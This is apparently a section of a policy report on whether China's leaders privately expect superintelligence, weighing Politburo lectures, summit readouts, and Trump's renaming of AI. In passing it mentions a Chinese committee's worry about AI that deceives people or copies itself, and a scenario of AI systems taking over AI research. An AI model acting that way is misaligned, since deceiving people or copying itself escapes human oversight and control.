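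## What is known of leaders' private views

Few outsiders hear what Chinese leaders say privately about AI. Those who do include the professors who lecture to the Politburo, the company founders whom Xi and Li Qiang meet, and foreign presidents. If the leaders are hiding a belief in superintelligence, these people have the best chance of noticing.

### How public and private beliefs come apart

The economist Timur Kuran gave the standard account of gaps between public and private views in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In his model, people deciding what to say in public weigh how much their words could help bring about the outcome they want, how others will reward or punish them, and how much they value being honest. A single official can rarely change a policy by speaking up, so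 rewards and punishments usually matter more.

Kuran also describes knowledge falsification, in which people hide what they think is true. This is closer to the question about superintelligence. Knowledge falsification can also change private beliefs, because people learn from what others say in public. If every official who expects superintelligence keeps quiet, their colleagues hear only doubts and may sincerely come to share them.

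Such a silence can end suddenly. If five ministers all privately expected superintelligence, the first might say so as soon as Xi hinted at it, the second after one colleague had spoken, the third after two, and so on. A single hint from Xi would then lead all five to speak. But if the second minister also waited for two colleagues, only the first would speak, even though all five still expected superintelligence. An outsider who saw one minister speak could not tell that the other four agreed.

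Researchers can measure the gap between stated and private views among ordinary citizens. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick gave some people a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus a sensitive one, and asked only how many they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's answer to it. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party, but this method put support at only 50 to 70 percent. The method needs hundreds of respondents, far more than the Politburo has members, and those members are unlikely to answer a survey.

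Kuran's account of preference falsification fits ministers better than it fits Xi, who has no superior to fear. But Xi's own expectations about AI may be badly informed if his subordinates tell him what they think he wants to hear.

Xi may also have no settled view. He could find superintelligence plausible after talking to a worried scientist and far-fetched after a briefing on factory robots. Visitors could then honestly form different impressions of what he believes.

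### Lectures, internal reports and anonymous sources

Politburo study sessions provide the closest thing outsiders have to a regular record of what the leaders hear about AI. According to ChinaTalk, the sessions last about two hours, and an academic's lecture usually takes up most of that time. Party functionaries choose the lecturer and work with the lecturer on the text. Preparation can include up to three rehearsals, and one professor spent more than three months preparing for a session in 2013.

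After so much preparation, a lecturer is unlikely to surprise Xi, and ChinaTalk concludes that the sessions mostly consolidate and spread views he already holds. The choice of lecturer may therefore offer evidence of those views, but analysts disagree about what it shows. ChinaTalk notes that both professors who had lectured to the Politburo on AI by April 2025 had spoken about AI's risks, and compares them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe. Helen Toner saw the choice of Zheng Nanning in 2025 as a sign of limited interest.

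The first lecturer, Gao Wen, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", as the believer in ChinaTalk's debate points out. But he gave his lecture in 2018, so the article does not show what he told the Politburo. The lectures are unpublished. They would be fairly good evidence of what the leaders heard, but the published readouts are much weaker evidence of what the leaders believed.

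Leaders also read internal reference reports (内参), which journalists and researchers write for officials on subjects too sensitive for the public. Senior leaders sometimes write instructions on them. A report on superintelligence with Xi's comments would be better evidence than anything cited in this debate, but nobody has presented one. Leaking confidential material can lead to prison, as it did for the journalist Gao Yu. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced her to seven years, later reduced to five, for passing a confidential Party document on ideology to a foreign website.

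Anonymous press sources can be good evidence of orders. The journalists who revealed the 2018 ban on the name "Made in China 2025", for example, had received the order themselves. But an anonymous official could know what Xi expects from AI only by hearing it from him or from someone close to him, and readers usually can't check which.

Meetings with company founders are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Li Qiang reportedly discussed the 2025 government work report with Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the final report promoted "AI+", large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. He infers that Liang failed to persuade Li to pursue AGI, if that was Liang's hope. But we don't know whether Liang tried, and Li could have been convinced and still left AGI out of a list of tasks for one year.

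### The Economist's case that Xi fears catastrophe

In August 2024, The Economist published an article titled *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* "Doomers" are people who think AI could destroy humanity. The article described a split in China's elite between those who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible and a group of scientists who feared catastrophe and whom the leadership listened to. It suggested that Xi took the scientists' concerns seriously.

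The Economist relied on several pieces of evidence. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned Xi in Beijing about catastrophic AI risks. In June 2024 Xi wrote an admiring letter to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who considers AI a threat to human existence. The following month, the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety. A study guide for officials, which Xi reportedly edited himself, then told them to give up unrestrained growth that sacrificed safety. It also described AI as something that would determine the fate of all humanity.

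Most of this evidence is public, so we can learn little from it about private views that differ from public ones. Kissinger's warning is the exception, but it shows only what Xi heard, not what he thought of it. The letter to Yao has another obvious explanation. ChinaTalk describes Yao as a prominent voice on AI safety but also as a key leader in training Chinese scientists and engineers, and Xi could admire him for the training alone.

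The plenum's line on safety is too vague to reveal much about leaders' private views. ChinaTalk noted in 2025 that the line had not yet led to much in practice, and argued that the leaders' actions would show whether they were serious about the risks.

The study guide is the strongest evidence. If Xi did edit it, he approved unusually grand language about AI in a text for Party officials, where he had no need to impress foreigners. But a government can say that AI will determine humanity's fate simply because it expects AI to transform the economy.

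The Economist's case looks better after Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in 2026, but "doomer" still seems too strong. He has encouraged companies to release their models openly, and in September 2026 Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that he and Trump had both rebuffed calls from the American tech industry to slow down. A leader who thought the danger was real but distant could support both policies, while one who thought AI might soon kill everyone would probably want to change at least one of them.

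### Who was in the room

Chinese and American experts also meet in unofficial "Track II" dialogues, whose participants can speak more freely than diplomats and often advise their governments. In a comment below ChinaTalk's debate, a reader with experience of such dialogues on AI wrote that they suggested "more skeptics than believers", but called this evidence "hardly dispositive".

The commenter did not list the participants or name the dialogues, so we do not know whether any of them had influence over Chinese policy. It is also unclear what the sceptics doubted. The sceptic in the debate doubts that China is racing to AGI, and someone could agree with him while expecting AGI within five years. But the commenter went on to write about nations' "dogmatic beliefs about AI's future", which suggests that the doubts were about the technology. The comment also dates from 2025, before a large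 jump in what AI could do.

We know more about the participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who were a very different group. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, list three major Chinese signatories of its 2024 statement: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The Western signatories included Bengio and Stuart Russell, among the best-known scientists warning about AI. The signatories declared that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes".

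None of the three Chinese signatories was listed as a serving official. People who were not worried had little reason to sign, so we cannot infer from the statement what most Chinese experts think. But it does show that some scientists the leadership respects take the danger seriously and put it within decades.

Wasil and Durgin collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks from AI, so they could not measure how many experts dismissed those risks. They found a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic, and security requirements in which a government committee urged caution about AI that could deceive people or copy itself. They note that their public sources give no insight into policymakers' private discussions.

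*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more recent, but it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence and that chose statements showing China might cooperate. The paper notes that Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have all warned about superhuman AI, help lead the national AI safety association founded in 2025. According to ChinaTalk, Xue has also lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. The leaders could therefore easily hear the case for worrying about superintelligence.

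A confidential survey of officials and policy advisers would be much better evidence than any of this, especially if they were asked when they expected AGI. Neither side in the debate has produced one, though one may exist. The closest substitutes are second-hand summaries. For example, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke claim that most influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and Rinehart quotes a report that most delegates to the national legislature considered it distant. Neither summary includes the sample, the questions or the dates by which people expected AGI.

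### Trump as a witness in September

The September summit in Washington gives reasons to be cautious about using Trump's accounts as evidence of Xi's private views, even though Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026 and talked freely about the meetings.

On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House the same day, Xi called for AI safeguards and human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump may have meant only that neither leader wanted to slow AI down, which seems to have been true, but his remark left out what Xi was asking for.

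Trump next wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), did not include such an agreement and called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments confirmed the most concrete result, a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

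Xi may just have been polite about the name, and Trump may have mistaken that for agreement. Foreign leaders' accounts are fairly reliable about agreements that both sides confirm, but much less reliable about what Xi liked or thought.

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two sides gave different accounts of what the leaders said about AI.

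| Account | What it contains about AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, 19 November | The leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 20 November | They agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Chinese readout | Xi called for the two countries to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control; Trump proposed cooperation on "superintelligence" |
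| English version of the readout | Only Xi's remarks on AI |

Trump's version comes from a brief digest, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In another short item, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump describes a wish to cooperate on safety rules, not an agreement.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview in which Bessent was more specific. He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, but said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" involving AI and at another that it covered only the launch of a "major military operation". The second promise is much narrower, since armed forces also use AI to choose targets, plan supplies and sort intelligence.

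The full Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), contains neither agreement. Xi's one sentence on AI comes after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telecoms fraud. He asks for better communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI is "always under human control", repeating his July speech word for word. The only agreement the readout lists is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

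The Americans had reason to emphasise results. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. Trump also rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A loose understanding with Xi would let him show some concern about safety without accepting international rules. Bessent wanted to reassure viewers that the deal would not slow American companies, and said they had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

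China had reasons to leave things out. A public promise about military AI could restrict its armed forces before negotiators had settled what the promise covered. Chinese officials have also disliked the word "guardrails". In March 2023, then foreign minister Qin Gang complained that Americans used it to mean China should not respond when attacked. But China does not always avoid such promises. MIRI notes that Xi publicly agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. If Xi had made a comparably clear promise in Shenzhen, China could have announced it, so the lack of an announcement makes Bessent's account somewhat less likely to be exact.

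Most likely, Xi repeated his general line about human control, Trump agreed, and the Americans later described this as something more definite. The meeting lasted only about an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan, so the two leaders probably had little time for the details of military AI.

The Chinese readout also uses 超级智能, one of the two Chinese words for superintelligence that are missing from the leadership texts up to July. In Xinhua's paraphrase, Trump lists it with farm goods and energy as an area for cooperation. This was the word's first appearance in official accounts of Xi's meetings, but it is almost no evidence of what Xi expects, because the editors were translating Trump's name for all AI, and Xi uses the ordinary term, 人工智能, in the same readout. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits the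 whole list, including farm goods and energy, so its editors were not necessarily avoiding superintelligence.

Trump may also use the word "superintelligence" loosely. Even if he remembered the conversation perfectly, "we discussed superintelligence" could mean that he and Xi had talked about chatbots and drones.

### Disbelief, withholding or neither

The private reports are slight evidence that the leaders do not expect superintelligence, at least not soon. If most of their advisers are sceptical, the leaders probably are too. But this evidence is second-hand and mostly anonymous, so it should not change anyone's mind much. For example, an analyst might start with a 20 percent probability that the leaders expect superintelligence, and think there is an 80 percent chance of hearing such reports if they do not expect it and a 60 percent chance if they do. The reports would then lower the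 analyst's estimate to about 16 percent.

These reports contain no positive evidence that Xi is withholding his views on AI's future. Such evidence would have to come from a credible witness to whom he had said more on the subject than he says in public. The American accounts of the Shenzhen meeting go further than the Chinese one on military rules, but they include no forecast from Xi.

However, a leader who kept a forecast of superintelligence out of his speeches would be unlikely to share it with Trump, who might make it public. The leader might confide in a few senior colleagues or the head of a secret programme, the people outsiders hear from least. The lack of evidence from private conversations is therefore only weak evidence that leaders are not withholding such a forecast.

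Xi may also be undecided, which could explain why The Economist saw signs that he shared the scientists' fears while Trump thought Xi agreed with him about leaving AI alone. But each observer may have noticed mainly what they were looking for.

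## How American leaders' words compare

People who contrast how American and Chinese leaders discuss superintelligence often compare American speech with Chinese documents. American politicians and officials seem to talk about superintelligence constantly, which makes the silence of China's leaders look odd. However, a podcast interview in Washington would differ from a five-year plan even if both governments believed the same things.

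### Plans and orders

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI is a useful test because some of his key officials believed in an AGI race. Like the State Council's "AI+" opinions, it consists mostly of tasks for agencies. But it also says that although nobody can predict technological change with certainty, the forces behind recent progress show little sign of fading, so AI might keep becoming more powerful and more general-purpose. This passage is more explicit about where the technology is going than anything in China's five-year plan, but it gives no date and does not use the term AGI.

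Ben Buchanan, special adviser on AI in Biden's White House, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term. He did not love the term AGI but thought it would fit. Buchanan had left office by then, and we do not know how many of his colleagues agreed. But his interview shows that officials can expect far more than cautious official wording about "general-purpose" systems suggests. If Chinese drafters were equally cautious, a search of their texts for 超级智能 ("superintelligence") would find nothing, even if their leaders expected it.

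Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than Biden's, and put more emphasis on American AI technology's worldwide lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Xi uses similar language when he compares AI with the steam engine and electricity. The orders Trump issued alongside the plan dealt with "woke" AI, permits for data centres and infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*.

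Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI is also practical, at least as summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies are to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, military information systems and civilian government systems. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump had put off signing an order on the subject less than two weeks earlier. A delay like that would probably never have become public in China.

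The clearest official call for an AGI race came from outside the administration. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission to advise it on China, and congressional leaders choose its members, so it does not speak for the president. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific discovery.

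The table matches each kind of American statement with its nearest Chinese equivalent.

| Kind of statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government plan | AI Action Plan, July 2025: an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance | "AI+" opinions, August 2025: a "revolutionary leap" in the productive forces |
| Leader's speech to foreigners | Trump at the UN, September 2026: AI is now "super intelligence" | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026: thinking machines and loss of control |
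| Advisory body | Congressional commission, 2024: a Manhattan Project for AGI | Industry ministry think tank, January 2026: a report that discusses AGI |
| Company head | Sam Altman of OpenAI: AGI within a few years | Eddie Wu of Alibaba: superintelligence through self-improving models |
| Former adviser's interview | Ben Buchanan, 2025: AGI quite likely during Trump's term | None known |

The two countries look more alike in this comparison than in the usual one. Both governments' plans are grand and vague, and company heads in both countries predict machines that match or surpass people. The widest gap is in the last row, because former Chinese officials do not go on podcasts to explain what the leadership expected. In the speeches, only the American president used the word "superintelligence", but he meant something unusual by it, so the difference there may be smaller than it seems.

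### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump hoped the rest of the world would follow. He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed that the United States had a large lead over China. In the same speech he compared warnings about AI to those about climate change and rejected international supervision, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

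Trump had disliked the old name, "artificial intelligence", for more than a year. At an AI summit in July 2025, he interrupted himself to say that he didn't like anything artificial and that "we should change the name", The Daily Beast reported in *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. The audience laughed, but he insisted he meant it.

He used the new name in his talks with Xi that week, and American officials used it throughout a press briefing on 25 September. Late that night the White House claimed that China had agreed to the name, and it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

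Beijing replied the next day that it respected the American wording, but it did not confirm any agreement about the name. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The offer of further talks suggests that they had not yet agreed on a name.

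ChinaTechNews translated the reply using the word "formulation", which is also the usual English word for a tifa. Chinese diplomats work with fixed formulations every day and would know the difference between respecting another government's wording and adopting it.

Chinese editors became more willing to quote the word "superintelligence". The Russian news agency Sputnik published a Chinese-language report on the September talks that seems to follow the official Chinese account. It used 人工智能, the ordinary term for AI, for both leaders' remarks. By the November meeting, Xinhua's editors were translating Trump's word literally.

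Trump made the change official on 29 September with an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, noted that the only consultation the order cited was a poll on Truth Social, Trump's own social network. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 percent went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

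On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. That month he also called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, although the order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*).

He was also starting to sound a little more cautious. On 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The Russian broadcaster RT had reported a similar remark in mid-October.

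### What a label reveals about belief

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever American law already counts as AI. That means any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set.

Trump's use of the word is poor evidence that he privately expects machines to surpass people. He disliked "artificial" long before he settled on "super", and both options in his poll were compliments. The order shows enthusiasm, but it does not forecast that AI will outdo the best humans at nearly everything. It describes today's systems as far beyond what people imagined when the name "artificial intelligence" was first used, and as the start of "a new era".

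The "hoax" remark doesn't show what Trump expects either. He was dismissing a danger, and someone can expect superintelligence but think it will be safe.

The renaming has also made it hard to learn anything by counting words in American texts. One undated White House page, *Lead the World in SI*, lists "America's SI Action Plan" among the president's achievements. The administration published this plan as the AI Action Plan in July 2025, 14 months before the order. The page also credits Melania Trump with launching the "Presidential Super Intelligence (SI) Challenge" for schools, which Tech Policy Press listed in 2025 as the Presidential AI Challenge. The staff seem to have replaced "AI" with "SI" in an older text. A researcher reading the page in ten years might conclude that the White House had adopted a national strategy for superintelligence in 2025.

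Agencies have not been consistent either. Giella found that the State Department calls an economic security programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Some politicians still use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, plainly did not mean all AI when he called for a ban on superintelligence in early December.

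In the earlier calculation, a single mention raised the probability that leaders expect superintelligence from 20 percent to 79 percent, because leaders who did not expect it almost never used the word. Suppose instead that leaders who do not expect superintelligence would use the word with probability 0.2, because it sounds impressive or because a foreign president likes the word, while the probability for leaders who do expect it stays at 0.3. The likelihood ratio then falls from 15 to 1.5, and one mention raises the probability from 20 percent to only about 27 percent.

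The word's absence also becomes less informative, and would lower the 20 percent only to about 18 percent. When people use a word for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, whether they use it is weak evidence of what they believe.

0.2 is probably much too high for Chinese texts written before September 2026, because Xi could not adopt a new name for AI as casually as Trump did. The figure has probably risen since. A Chinese official might now write 超级智能 out of courtesy to Washington, as the editors of the November readout did when they reported Trump's remarks. Analysts who find the word in a future leadership text will have to check whether its author means a machine that surpasses people or is just using the American name for AI.

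### Why Americans say more

American politicians compete for attention, and a dramatic position on AI can win it. When Sanders called for the ban, he also declared AI a "national emergency". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would refuse to say "SI" except for a model that had reached, or nearly reached, the "high bar" of real superintelligence. All three gained publicity by contradicting the president or demanding more than he would accept. A Chinese provincial leader who formally rejected Xi's wording would probably lose his job.

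Companies also supply politicians with much of their vocabulary. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe essays in which chief executives such as Altman predict AGI within a few years and warn of what will happen if China builds it first. OpenAI says that without the policies it wants, "America loses". The executives are also close to the government. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed the renaming order after a White House summit with technology executives. Stanciuc reports that the pages Trump posted online carried his signature and those of six technology leaders, including the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Chinese founders also meet their country's leaders, but mostly in private, and Chinese executives don't sign State Council opinions.

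Journalists get officials to say many things they would never put in a document. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people, and that he worried about such things. This is modest evidence about Vance's beliefs, but it is better than anything we have for a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. No journalist has had the chance to ask Li Qiang, for example, whether he has read a Chinese translation of *AI 2027*.

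Trump's habit of improvising also affects the comparison. His July 2025 digression about the word "artificial" eventually became federal policy. Chinese leaders may digress just as much in private, but editors can remove such remarks before the public sees them.

For these reasons, American leaders are likely to say more about superintelligence than Chinese leaders who believe the same things. The difference in how much they talk about it mostly reflects their political systems, so it doesn't show that only the Americans take the idea seriously. Some American statements are still useful evidence of what leaders believe. Buchanan, for example, had little to gain by giving a rough date for a technology whose name he didn't much like, so his interview probably reflects what he thought.

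### Europe and Britain

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave one of the most specific forecasts by any political leader. In a May 2025 speech on the EU's budget, she said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026.

That November a group of scientists asked her to retract the forecast, complaining that the Commission had relied partly on statements by the heads of AI companies, who profit from such predictions. If they were right, her words are better evidence of who her staff had been reading than of her own judgement.

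Von der Leyen's forecast of human-level AI in 2026 caused her little trouble beyond an embarrassing letter. No European region borrowed heavily to prepare for it, whereas Chinese provinces probably would have if Xi had made the same prediction. Her willingness to give a date therefore does not show that a Chinese leader with the same expectation would give one.

The British record is more relevant, because British leaders and officials have named the danger without giving a date. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI not aligned with human aims. Like a Chinese plan, the strategy was a drafted document that had to guide ministries, so a plan can include such a sentence. The Chinese drafters either did not think of one, did not want one or could not get one approved.

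Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, went further in a speech on 26 October 2023. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI that people sometimes call superintelligence, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Xi could have given almost exactly this kind of undated warning in July 2026, when he spoke about loss of control without saying what kind of AI he meant. Sunak had a particular reason to speak, since he was about to host the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, but Xi was also opening an international AI conference.

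At Bletchley Park six days later, signatories including Britain, the United States, China and the EU warned in a joint declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in keeping AI under control. They attributed these risks to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Within a week, Sunak had named superintelligence in his own speech and his government had signed a text that left it out. Negotiators from 28 countries had to accept the declaration, much as Politburo members have to accept a Party document. This is another reason to give the absence of "superintelligence" from Xi's speeches more weight than its absence from the plans.

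The British statements are unusual, so they can't show how often leaders who worry about superintelligence say so. Many other heads of government have never given a warning like Sunak's, and foreign analysts rarely treat their silence as evidence of what those leaders believe.
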